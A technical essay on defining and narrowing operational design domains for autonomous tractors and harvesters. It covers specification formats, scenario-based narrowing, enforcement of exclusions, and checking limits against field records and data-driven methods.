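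The compromise saves work but accepts the permissive risk one level further down. An engineer who writes "stubble field" without further detail has also included charred stubble and stubble standing in water. Felske and colleagues advise caution at permissive borders for this reason. It makes sense to add the most detail where the sensors or brakes are most sensitive. For example, the colour of the stubble may affect how well a camera picks out a person, so it needs more detail than the tractor's colour, which hardly affects safety.

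### Limits that depend on other conditions

Some limits depend on other conditions. In one of ASAM's examples, the speed limit is 80 km/h, but 40 km/h in heavy fog. Without a conditional statement, the manufacturer would have to exclude heavy fog or accept a 40 km/h limit in all weather.

Separate limits on each attribute cannot describe a boundary that depends on a combination of attributes. Connected Places Catapult gives the example rule "cannot use rural roads at night". This rule should remove only one of Shakeri's six situations, the one that combines rural roads with night. Excluding night altogether would remove three, and excluding rural roads altogether would remove two.

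Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but the notation can already express simple ones. "If *A*, then *B*" means the same as "not (*A* and not *B*)", so the fog rule becomes "not (heavy fog and speed above 40 km/h)". The notation cannot yet express a duration, such as "no rain during the past hour". A tractor maker would probably need this, because soil stays slippery after rain stops.

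Conditional statements also prevent mistakes when engineers combine two ODDs. ASAM describes one ODD for highways, with speeds up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another for urban roads, with speeds up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. An engineer who merged them attribute by attribute would allow 130 km/h on a wet highway, which neither ODD includes. ASAM's merged version therefore ties rain and the lower speed limit to urban roads. A tractor maker could make the same mistake when merging an ODD for cultivating with one for mowing.

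A clearly written boundary can still be a poor one. Connected Places Catapult calls an ODD "reasonable" if it contains only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle enters them. An ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken fails this test, because another driver may overtake at any moment. An ODD that excludes cyclists can pass if the vehicle stays on roads with restricted access. Similarly, a tractor maker can exclude night work, but can exclude people from the field only if a fence or a guard keeps them out. The test may be too strict about weather for a tractor, because a tractor can stop within a few metres when it starts to rain.

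### Units, measurements and tolerances

The concept paper separates an attribute, such as rain, from the parameters that quantify it, such as millimetres per hour. Every parameter needs a unit unless it is a plain ratio. Engineers can define a term by its measurements, but they have to check the definitions against each other. In two of ASAM's examples, rain is heavy if more than 5 mm falls per hour and the drops are larger than 1 mm, and light if both values are below those limits. A team that used both definitions would have no term for rain of 6 mm per hour with drops of 0.5 mm.

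A limit also needs a measuring method. "Stubble up to 15 cm" could refer to the average height or the tallest patch. A field that averages 14 cm may have 25 cm patches where the harvester's cutter bar passed over a hollow, and those patches hide more of a person lying on the ground.

Weather can be measured by a physical property, such as droplet size, or by its effect, such as visibility. Connected Places Catapult finds that physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle, but forecasts and historical records seldom include them in enough detail. Visibility is easier for people to understand, but each type of sensor may need its own visibility limit.

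Every sensor has some error. Suppose the tractor needs visibility of at least 60 m and its sensor can be wrong by 5 m in either direction. A reading of 62 m could then mean a true visibility of only 57 m. To be certain of 60 m, the tractor must require a reading of at least 65 m. It will therefore sometimes stop when the true visibility is between 60 and 70 m. Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem. ASAM wants even uncertain situations to end in a plain yes or no, and a safety margin like this is one way to achieve that.

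### Forms that a computer can check

Engineers can describe the boundary in ordinary sentences. For road vehicles, ISO (2023) sets requirements for both the format and the list of attributes, and BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) adds more examples and guidance on the grammar. But a team with thousands of test scenarios needs software to sort them into inside and outside, which requires a stricter form.

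The main candidate is OpenODD, which ASAM released as version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). The standard defines a data model and shows how to write it in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in tables such as spreadsheets, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios. Users can translate descriptions between these formats and can describe both the operational domain and the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

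Iggulden (2026) reports in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026* that Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division is applying OpenODD to its driverless vans. Andreas Richter, who manages this work, described the standard as independent of any particular list of attributes. A tractor maker could therefore use it with farm attributes. However, no farm machinery manufacturer helped write the standard, and ASAM's project on extending its simulation standards to off-road vehicles is still at the concept stage.

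In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote a template in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. The template gives each attribute a data type and, where useful, an allowed range and a default value. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m, so the software rejects a mistyped width of 28 m. The side of the road traffic drives on has no default, so the engineer must choose one. The software can export the result to other formats, including YAML.

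Skoglund and colleagues support only restrictive ODDs, although they note that default values could imitate permissive ones. Defaults also bring back some of the risk of permissive ODDs. If an engineer forgets to set the lane width, the finished file will contain the default of 2.7 m, and a reviewer will not see that nobody chose it. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical values explicitly, which a tractor maker could enforce by giving those attributes no default.

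Two valid statements can contradict each other, and neither a data format nor a range check will detect this. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that does. It translates a YAML description into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. If no such values exist, the statements contradict each other and the ODD is empty.

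The tool can also classify a situation as inside or outside the ODD. In the researchers' example, a parking assistant needs a parking area longer than 12 m on a curve. It must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the location is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver classifies a 13 m area on a curve, on a snowy shoulder, as outside the ODD because snow and shoulder occur together, though snow alone would not have excluded it. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

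Missing values can mislead users of such a tool. The solver checks whether any values satisfy the formulas, so if the description of the situation omits the surface, the solver can fill in a dry one and return "inside". A cautious engineer would also check whether any possible surface would put the situation outside.

### A specification for the cultivating tractor

The example below loosely follows the style of VeriODD. Its limits for region, rain, stubble and working depth come from Felske and colleagues. The other limits and the measuring methods are invented.

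```
default: restrictive          # anything not mentioned is outside

working_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    region: Europe
    process: cultivating
    working_depth: <= 15 cm
    ground: stubble_field or cultivated_field
    stubble_height: <= 15 cm  # tallest of 20 ruler readings
    precipitation: none       # rain sensor dry for 10 minutes
    visibility: >= 30 m       # sensor error up to 5 m
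    speed: <= 12 km/h
    person: any
    soil_type, slope, temperature, wind, time_of_day: any

too_fast_in_dust:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    speed: > 8 km/h
    visibility: < 60 m        # sensor error up to 5 m

tractor_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND: working_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR: too_fast_in_dust
```

The line for the ground includes cultivated fields because the tractor turns a stubble field into a cultivated one as it works. If the line listed only stubble fields, the tractor would leave its ODD the first time it turned on soil it had already loosened. The last two blocks form the conditional statement, which requires 60 m of visibility instead of 30 m when the tractor drives faster than 8 km/h.

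In each of the three situations below, the tractor is cultivating a dry field in Denmark to a depth of 12 cm, at 10 km/h and in stubble 12 cm high.

| Situation | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility reading of 120 m, a walker on the headland, green shoots among the stubble | Inside | All limits met, and nobody limited the colour of the stubble |
| Visibility reading of 62 m in the tractor's own dust | Outside | True visibility may be only 57 m, too little above 8 km/h |
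| Visibility reading of 120 m, a cow in the field | Outside | The specification does not mention cows |

The first answer follows from the rules, but it may surprise the team if all the training pictures show yellow stubble. In the second situation, the tractor can get back inside the boundary by slowing to 8 km/h.

The original description is ambiguous about cows because it requires the tractor to detect people but not other objects. This could mean that cows may be present and the tractor can ignore them, or that the tractor may only work where there are no cows. The specification above adopts the second meaning, so somebody has to keep cattle out of the field. If a cow gets in anyway, the tractor will be outside its ODD and may not detect this, because nobody required it to recognise cows. The manufacturer can make a fence a condition of use, or require the tractor to detect large animals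 too, and test that it does.

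## Narrowing the conditions to one environment

The tractor's specification has clear limits, but it still covers every dry stubble field in Europe, on any slope and any soil, by day or night. A team that had to prove the tractor safe in all of them would never finish. Felske and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which conditions to exclude. Engineers write short scenarios that the current description seems to allow, ask whether the machine could cope with each one, and change the description if the machine could not.

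The engineers compare the ODD with the set of scenarios and use each to correct the other, a process they call iterative verification. They test the machine only afterwards, within the conditions that remain.

### The procedure step by step

1. Describe the use case, meaning the job, the machine's part in it and the surroundings. It may begin as "tilling a wheat stubble field" and grow to include all weather, urban and rural areas, and the whole of Europe.
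2. Collect the three things that limit the ODD: the functional requirements (what the machine has to do), the system's capabilities (what its sensors, software and brakes can manage) and the results of the HARA.
3. Write a first ODD from these, restrictive as a whole and permissive within each attribute that it mentions.
4. Write scenarios from the use case, working through the seven layers from the shape of the field to the work process. A team may also do this before step 3.
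5. Compare the two. Look for parts of the ODD that no scenario covers, scenarios that cross a fixed limit, and scenarios inside the limits that the machine could not handle.
6. Add scenarios, redraw the ones that cross a limit, or cut the ODD.
7. Check the result against the use case and the three inputs, and go back to step 4. Stop when nobody can find another scenario that would force a change.

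Felske and colleagues illustrate the loop with a drawing in which the ODD is a large hexagon and the scenarios are small hexagons on top of it. At first the scenarios leave more than half of the large hexagon bare, and one sticks out over a fixed edge. The team redraws that scenario and adds others, but one of the new scenarios also sticks out. At the end the scenarios fill the large hexagon except for some corners that the machine's capabilities rule out. The team cuts off those corners, and the cuts become new fixed limits.

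In step 6, they prefer adding scenarios to changing the ODD. That seems right, because a part of the ODD may lack scenarios only because nobody has thought about it yet, and a team that removes it will never find out which scenarios it missed. Step 7 is necessary because any change to the ODD can alter the ratings in the HARA.

Carmakers work in a similar loop, though less tidily. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at car manufacturers and their suppliers. One described starting with the use case, looking for the conditions in which it really occurs, and deriving the ODD from those. Another described starting with an ODD, keeping only the use cases that fit it, and adjusting both "back and forth" until they agree. Felske and colleagues accept starting with either the use case or the ODD.

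The stopping rule is the weakest part of the procedure because a team can satisfy it by running out of ideas before it has covered everything. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees knew of no standard way to tell whether an ODD is complete. Collecting scenarios from people who did not write the ODD, such as farmers and contractors, would probably help.

### Six scenarios for the cultivating tractor

The first description is the one given earlier, for dry stubble fields anywhere in Europe. Felske and colleagues first hold four scenarios against it.

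In the first scenario, a John Deere tractor cultivates a rectangular field surrounded by woods in rural France in good weather. This scenario leads to no restriction. The second takes place at dusk in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, with a cow at the edge of the field. It shows that "fields in Europe" includes hills, which leads to a slope limit of 10% (a rise of 10 m over 100 m), on the assumption that functional safety is harder to ensure on steeper ground. However, the slope in the scenario is itself at most 10%, so the scenario already falls within the limit it is supposed to justify.

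In the third scenario, the software might mistake a tall person for a tree, so the researchers exclude people 2 m or taller. In the fourth, a pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field in winter, next to a construction site, so they also exclude snow and frozen ground. In the same round, they fix the tractor model as "Tractor X" and limit the implement to a width of 10 m, without naming a scenario for either.

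In another scenario, Tractor X works in an urban part of Denmark in dense fog at twilight. In the next, it prepares to cultivate a field beside a lake in Poland with a 5 m implement while a man sits on an old well in the field. Felske and colleagues conclude that collecting data on every environmental condition in Europe would be too complex, so they limit the region to Germany. They also set a minimum visibility of 50 m because of the fog, and start with a single implement.

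| Attribute | First description | After four scenarios | After six scenarios | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Any | Up to 10% | Up to 10% | Scenario 2, Alpine foothills |
| People | Any | Under 2 m tall | Under 2 m tall | Scenario 3, tall person taken for a tree |
| Ground | Any soil | No snow or frost | No snow or frost | Scenario 4, winter field |
| Tractor | Any | Tractor X | Tractor X | No scenario named |
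| Implement | Any cultivator | Up to 10 m wide | Implement Y | None named for the width; scenarios 5 and 6 for the single model |
| Visibility | Any | Any | At least 50 m | Scenario 5, dense fog |
| Region | Europe | Europe | Germany | Scenarios 5 and 6, too much data to collect |

The remaining conditions cover one tractor with one cultivator on German stubble fields of moderate slope, in dry and fairly clear weather. They are far easier to test than the first description, although they still include every soil type and every hour of the day.

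The explanation of the cuts doesn't mention the cow, the lake or the old well from the scenarios, and a tractor that has to detect only people might drive into any of them. Restricting the region to Germany removes the Polish scenario, but German fields have wells and lakes too. Moving the sixth scenario to Germany would force another change, so the example is unfinished by the researchers' own stopping rule.

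Limiting the conditions to Germany is also a rough way to reduce the data needed. Soil and weather do not change at a national border, and a Danish field just north of the border is probably more like a German field just south of it than either is like a field in the Bavarian hills. A team short of data might do better to limit soil types, crops or relief, and let those limits determine the region.

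### Wheat harvesting

In the second example, trained staff must first harvest the headland so that the autonomous combine harvester can detect a clear edge between the field and its surroundings. The harvester may then work day and night, except in heavy rain or dense fog. Tractors with human drivers may carry away grain or sow the next crop in the same field, and the operator who supervises the harvester coordinates them. Anyone in the field must be inside a machine.

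Felske and colleagues again write six scenarios. The first two take place in New Zealand and Portugal, which shows that the description covers the whole world. They narrow the region to Portugal because no machine certificate is valid worldwide and because they want an ODD of manageable size. Certification alone would not require so small a region, since European machinery law applies across the EU. They also restrict the crop to winter wheat and add a limit on slope.

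Other scenarios widen the ODD instead. In one, a pedestrian with a dog crosses the far side of the field. In another, spectators gather along the edge, several of them with umbrellas. The researchers conclude that nobody can effectively keep people out under normal working conditions, so they include people in the ODD, with and without objects in their hands, and the harvester has to cope with them.

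Because a tractor can trail a dense cloud of dust, the ODD also excludes harvester operation when dust reduces visibility to 50 m or less. For fog and heavy rain, the limit is 25 m. Felske and colleagues say that dense dust behaves much like fog but do not explain why the limits differ. At a visibility of 40 m, the harvester would be inside its ODD in fog and outside it in dust, so it would have to tell the two apart. With a minimum distance to other machines, the engineers do not have to predict where those machines will go.

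The last round of narrowing adds limits for grain moisture and humidity, because on a foggy morning the harvester might be able to drive safely while the wheat is too damp to cut. The researchers put these limits in a smaller ODD for the harvesting process, which sits inside the larger one next to the ODD for driving. The example ends with letters in place of values for the slope, moisture, humidity and distance limits.

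### Reasons for a cut, and the hours it costs

Felske and colleagues assume that every change has a justified and documented reason, but they leave out most of the reasons. In a real project, engineers need to write the reasons down. Heyn and colleagues heard that engineers often fail to record their assumptions about operating conditions as assumptions, so others later take them for facts. A note beside each limit should also give the hours of autonomous work lost to it, because a farmer buys an autonomous tractor for the hours it works alone.

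Excluding a condition loses only the hours in which the farmer could otherwise have worked, which are fewer than the hours in which the condition occurs. Excluding frozen ground loses almost no working time, since a cultivator can hardly get into it anyway, and excluding rain loses less than it seems, because farmers avoid working wet soil. Road freight, by contrast, moves in nearly all weather. The *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) from Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, reports that bad weather constrained the company's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora has since validated its trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind.

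Limited capability is the most common reason for excluding a condition. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for carmakers from the University of York, divides such limits into those of perception, as when a low sun dazzles a camera, and those of the vehicle's own performance, as when ice lengthens the stopping distance. The 50 m visibility limit is a perception limit. In autumn it would exclude foggy nights and early mornings, when a driverless tractor is especially useful because nobody wants to sit in the cab. In dry weather it would also exclude hours when the soil is ideal for cultivating, because the tractor raises the most dust then.

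Farmers in the United States already lose time in this way. John Deere sells equipment that lets some of its tractors till fields without a driver. Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviews Tyler Zima, who manages the product at the dealer RDO Equipment. The tractor stops for dust and starts again when the dust clears. If a tailwind keeps blowing dust ahead of the tractor, it may stop and start repeatedly, so the farmer has to change direction or drive it by hand that day. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, reports that wind-blown debris also stops the machines, and that experienced users now lay out their fields to suit the wind.

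The length of each stop matters as much as the number of stops. If the tractor stops ten times in a night and restarts by itself after a minute each time, the farmer loses ten minutes of work. If somebody has to drive out each time, and that takes half an hour, the farmer loses five hours of work and most of the benefit.

The slope limit is set because of risk, and it excludes particular fields, or parts of them, for the whole season. It could matter a good deal in hilly country, though a farmer on flat land would not notice it. LfL's *Erosionsatlas Bayern 2018* (2019), a map from Bavaria's agricultural research agency, gives a mean slope of 5.5% for the state's arable land and shows fields that average 12% or more. Such averages give only a rough idea of the limit's effect, because they do not show how much of the land is steeper than 10%.

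One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees suggested using the HARA directly to set the ODD, based on how often the vehicle would meet a hazardous situation. For example, the ODD could exclude fields with a public footpath, but this would make the hazard rarer only if farmers kept the tractor off those fields.

Certification and the cost of data lead to other cuts, which affect customers very unequally. The limit to Portugal leaves a Portuguese farmer's hours of use unchanged but prevents a Spanish farmer from using the machine at all. According to Zima, Deere takes orders in 47 American states, and California is not among them because its law requires an operator in the vehicle. Limits on implements also exclude some farmers entirely. In January 2026 the system was compatible with five of Deere's tillage tools, and a farmer whose cultivator came from another manufacturer could not use it.

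Excluding too many conditions can leave a machine that is safe but can rarely operate. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees complained of overly cautious ODDs. Developers who don't know the real conditions start with very tight limits and extend them in small steps, each with its own proof, which can prolong development. Felske and colleagues instead start with wide limits and narrow them, so the team has at least looked at what it excludes.

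In *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, Fraunhofer IESE goes further and doubts that the approach is ready for off-road machines at all. It argues that even a simple off-road environment needs a vast set of rules, and that worst-case limits constantly restrict the machine to guard against rare events. The institute would rather let the machine assess the risk in each situation and adapt its safety settings as it works.

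The complaint about worst cases is fair, because a fixed limit of 50 m stops a slow tractor as well as a fast one, even though the slow one could stop within a few metres. But engineers would have to prove the adaptive version safe in every state it can adopt, which again requires knowing the conditions in which it will run. A few conditional limits, such as a lower speed in dust, recover some of the lost hours and require much less proof.

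### Who makes an exclusion true

An exclusion reduces the manufacturer's work only if the machine stays out of the excluded conditions. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) explain this for cars in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*. A restricted ODD shrinks both the tests and the safety case (the structured argument that the vehicle is safe), but the safety case is incomplete until someone has shown that the vehicle will not leave the ODD.

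For each exclusion, somebody must be able to say what enforces it. The machine can detect the condition and stop, or the site can prevent the condition from arising through a fence, a locked gate or the choice of field. If neither does, the exclusion is declared but not enforced. The exclusions in the cultivation example differ widely in whether and how they are enforced.

| Exclusion | Who could make it true | What could go wrong |
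|---|---|---|
| Fields outside Germany | The machine, from its satellite position | Little |
| Slope above 10% | Whoever chooses the field, from an elevation map; the machine, with a tilt sensor | A gentle field can contain a steep bank, and the sensor responds only once the tractor is on it |
| Snow or frozen ground | The farmer, by checking before work; the machine, for snow | Frost under stubble is hard to see, and it can set in overnight |
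| Visibility below 50 m | The machine, by measuring it | Sensor error, or a sudden cloud of dust |
| Other tractors and implements | The manufacturer, by blocking the software on them | Somebody modifies the implement |
| People of 2 m or taller | Nobody | Such a person walks into the field |

Some of these rely on somebody doing a job before the tractor starts, and the description can help with that. Andreas Richter, interviewed in *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles' approach to ODD definition* (James, 2023), mentioned using the ODD to assess possible sites before real-world tests. A dealer could check a farmer's fields against the slope limit in the same way. The frost check is weaker because the farmer has to remember it every cold evening. The manufacturer should therefore list it in the operating instructions as the farmer's task and consider a soil thermometer as well.

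The last row has no such remedy. The specification excludes both fog and tall people to make up for weak perception. A camera can register fog even when it cannot pick out a person in it, but software that mistakes a tall person for a tree cannot register that an excluded person has appeared. If it could, the exclusion would be unnecessary. The choice of site does not help either, unless a fence keeps everyone out. Hawkins wants manufacturers to show that the vehicle detects when its conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. In this case the tractor would not detect the change and would keep cultivating.

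The argument that very few people are that tall is about risk, so it belongs in the HARA, with an estimate of how often the event will happen. Deleting tall people from the ODD removes the event from the analysis without making it any rarer. The estimate would also have to include people who only look tall to a camera, such as somebody standing on a straw bale or carrying a child on their shoulders.

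Felske and colleagues have two replies to this. First, they never meant either of their simplified examples to yield a usable ODD. The software that confuses people with trees is imaginary, so it would be unfair to read the 2 m limit as a design proposal. Second, they want engineers to write test scenarios that deliberately leave the ODD, to see how the machine behaves there. They also want the people in the tests to vary realistically in body size, skin tone, clothing and behaviour.

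The second reply is more useful, because a test with a dummy 2.05 m tall would expose the problem before the tractor encountered a person of that height. The tractor would still not stop, however. The team could retrain the software, fence the field, or make the tractor stop for every upright object that is not on its map. The last option would lose working hours to false stops. The rule in the wheat example, that people belong inside the ODD if nobody can keep them out, is better than the one in the cultivation example. A team could apply it to every exclusion that turns out to be declared but not enforced, and either bring the condition back into the ODD or give somebody the job of preventing it.

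### Constructed examples and a real product

Both examples are invented, and the pictures of the scenarios are AI-generated. Two of the four researchers work for CLAAS E-Systems, part of a large manufacturer of harvesters, so the procedure comes partly from people who build such machines. But no manufacturer appears to have published a case of narrowing a product's ODD this way and then testing the product.

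Deere's tillage system shows that manufacturers narrow the conditions anyway. Zima lists the permitted tractors, implements and states, and Reichenberger reports that the system is for corn and soy and that Deere began in North America because of its large fields. Neither account mentions an ODD or a set of scenarios, and some of the limits came from experience in the field. In 2024 the tractors stopped for many things that Zima thought they should have ignored. Users also learned to simplify their field shapes. Zima's rule of thumb is that a corner needing fewer than four passes should be left outside the boundary and tilled manually. With a 10 m implement, that would exclude any strip narrower than 40 m.

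Within the remaining conditions, seven of the dealer's customers tilled 13,000 acres (about 5,300 hectares) autonomously in 2025. The tractors ran for five hours or more on almost half of roughly 70 days of use that autumn. These figures come from a company that sells the system, and they do not separate the hours when the limits prevented autonomous work from those when farmers preferred to drive.

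Deere does not exclude people from the field. If the cameras detect a person or a vehicle, the tractor stops and waits until an operator returns to it. If it meets an obstacle it cannot drive over, it stops and sends five pictures to a monitoring team, which decides whether it may go around. So if the software mistook a tall person for a tree, the tractor would probably still stop, and someone would look at the pictures before it moved again.

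## Checking the description against records of real operation

When engineers narrow an ODD with scenarios, they compare two descriptions they wrote themselves. These can agree perfectly and still not match the fields where the tractor will work. Weather archives, maps and machine logs allow a more independent check.

An accident at the Jimblebar mining hub in Western Australia shows where records of real operation would help. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an unloaded autonomous truck lost traction as a weather system passed and slid into the path of a loaded one, but nobody was hurt. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining mentioned suspending work in "adverse weather" but gave no guidance on heavy rain. Engineers could replace "adverse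 weather" with a rainfall limit by comparing rainfall records with the trucks' logs of wheel slip. The trade outlet Fully Loaded reported that the state regulator considers it critical to verify local conditions.

### Comparing the limits with weather, maps and logs

In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) plan sensor recordings for trucks and trams. They compare the defined ODD with the recorded ODD, which is everything the sensors have captured so far. They use the gaps to decide where to record next, and repeat the comparison until the coverage is adequate.

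A tractor team could cut its logs into one-minute segments, record the value of each attribute for every segment, and check the segments against the specification. The team would learn how many hours of ordinary farm work fall inside the limits, which limit excludes most of the rest, and which parts of the ODD no segment covers.

Few logs contain every attribute, so the team also needs outside sources. Kroth and colleagues use the weather service Open-Meteo and the map OpenStreetMap. They caution that Open-Meteo calculates past weather from models, so its values may differ from what the vehicle met, and that some of OpenStreetMap's user-contributed content may be out of date. Temporary changes such as construction sites are hard to find in any database. Weather archives don't record the dust behind a cultivator, so the team needs a sensor on or near the tractor to measure it.

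Averages can also hide a breach of the operating limits. If 2 mm of rain falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, an hourly record shows 2 mm per hour, which counts as light rain, even though the rate during those five minutes was 24 mm per hour.

A digital map may not match the site. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes an intersection that existed in a mine's control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. An autonomous truck due to turn there collided with a water cart, whose driver did not know the truck's path. Somebody therefore has to visit the site as well as check the map.

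Software could do much of the sorting. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling each segment of a fleet's logs with the driving behaviour and the ODD conditions, then calculating how much the logs cover.

More hours of logging do not help if the machine never enters the conditions being checked. A tractor that stops when visibility falls to 50 m records almost nothing about work at 30 m, and a farmer who distrusts it on steep banks never takes it there. Nearly all its recorded hours will lie inside the ODD, whether or not the ODD suits the farm. Loggers on tractors with human drivers give a more representative record, since those tractors work in whatever conditions farmers accept.

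### Missing attributes and impossible combinations

An attribute missing from the description has no column in the log, so engineers must look for its effects. They can collect the stops, near misses and operator interventions that happened while every listed attribute was well within its limits. Suppose a tractor keeps stopping in one corner of a field, although slope, visibility and stubble height are the same as elsewhere. An engineer who inspects the corner might find irrigation hoses, which the description doesn't list.

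Robotaxis have had a similar problem with water. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, so the company paused its San Francisco service. A rainfall limit alone would be a poor way to identify flooded streets, or flooded hollows in a stubble field, because water collects in low places and stays after the rain stops.

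*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a more exact sign that something is missing: situations in the same class have different failure rates. Engineers should keep dividing the conditions into finer classes until every situation within a class probably has the same rate. If the tractor misses 1% of test dummies on dry stubble in the morning and 6% in the evening, "dry stubble" is too coarse, and the team should consider the angle of the sun. Wiesbrock concedes that dividing conditions this systematically is hardly feasible with realistic resources.

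Descriptions also contain combinations of conditions that never occur. If temperature and precipitation have separate limits, the ODD may include snow at 30 °C, and a test-generating program may produce a test for it. Engineers can delete physically impossible combinations, such as dense dust rising from waterlogged soil.

Testers should be cautious about deleting a combination of conditions merely because it is absent from the records. If fog and frost never occurred together on 200 recorded nights, they could still occur together on up to about 1.5% of nights, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes the nights are independent, so it doesn't hold for 200 nights from one mild autumn.

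### Computing the boundary from data

A team can also calculate the operating limits from the data instead of checking experts' limits against it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at the German Aerospace Center. The method treats each record as a point whose coordinates are the attribute values, so it suits numerical attributes such as slope and visibility better than categories such as crop type.

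Engineers first sort the records into those that belong inside the ODD and those that do not. The software merges inside records that the instruments could not tell apart, and surrounds each remaining record *i* with a bell-shaped function:

*a*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ) / *w*ᵢₖ)²)

Here *x* is the situation in question, *k* runs over the attributes, and *w* is the width of the bell. The value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The software then combines all the bells into one score:

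*A*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ(*x*))

If a new situation scores 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold.

Each bell's width depends on the gaps between neighbouring records. A record in a crowded region gets a bell wide enough to bridge the gaps around it, while an isolated record gets a very narrow one. If a record marked as outside still scores too high, the software repeatedly shrinks the bell that contributes most until the score is low enough. To set the threshold, the engineers hold back some inside records and decide what share of inside situations they can accept excluding, for instance 10%.

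Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial ODDs with two to twelve attributes and on a system that warns aircraft of collisions. For the aircraft system, they already knew the true ODDs and had 622,110 records for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance. More than 99% of the situations that the method placed inside an ODD were really inside it. But the records did not cover large parts of either ODD, and with the threshold set to exclude 10% of situations like the recorded ones, the method recognised only 59% of the test situations inside the true vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

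A simpler method draws the tightest convex shape around all the records, like a stretched rubber band, so it includes any hole in the middle. The researchers tested both methods on a region they had deliberately excluded, where two aircraft are at most 300 feet apart vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest point. The convex shape wrongly included 55% of the test points there. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it also had records marked as outside the ODD. A tractor's ODD could have such a hole where low sun and dust occur together, although each is harmless alone.

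Two older statistical methods ranked points slightly better than the new method on all the two-attribute shapes. With five attributes, 1,000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the boundary included 86% of the points that should have been outside, so the step with the held-back records is essential. The new method's main advantage may be that the same records always produce the same boundary, whatever their order, which makes it easier to audit.

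Christensen and colleagues also warn that the boundary follows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore includes any unsafe condition that appears among the inside records and excludes safe conditions that nobody recorded. They have not tested the effect of mislabeled records or of conditions that change after development.

### Adding frequencies to the limits

This method merges repeated records, so a thousand dry afternoons count the same as one. That is sensible for drawing a boundary around the conditions that can occur, but it discards their frequencies, which testers need to decide how much each condition should count in an average.

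Wiesbrock illustrates the problem using software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. A tractor's measured detection rate likewise depends on the share of tests done in dust.

Wiesbrock therefore turns the ODD into a probability distribution, in four steps:

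1. Divide each attribute into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
2. Give each class a frequency from weather tables or other statistics, ignoring all other attributes for the moment.
3. Describe how the attributes depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are looser, such as temperatures that rise towards midday, and get a setting for how much they scatter.
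4. Let an algorithm calculate the frequency of every combination so that it respects both the single frequencies and the dependencies.

The fourth step saves the most work, because nobody has to estimate how often a windy, dry, dusty evening occurs. Engineers can also check the calculated frequencies against field records.

The software draws each test by picking a combination of classes according to its frequency, then a value within each class. For the tractor, it might pick a dry September evening with visibility between 60 and 100 m, then an exact visibility of 74 m. If the team already has test results from an unrepresentative mix of conditions, it can reweight them by the same frequencies, though this changes how certain the result is.

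The model also gives a number of tests. Let *q* be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate the team expects, which Wiesbrock sets at half of *q*. The team needs at least

*n* = (*u*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *v*√(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *p*)²

tests. The constants *u* and *v* depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good machine and of passing a bad one. With risks of 20% and 5%, they are 0.84 and 1.64. A limit of one failure in 100 then takes about 2,000 tests, and one in 10,000 takes about 200,000. Numbers like these mostly require simulation, which Wiesbrock recommends.

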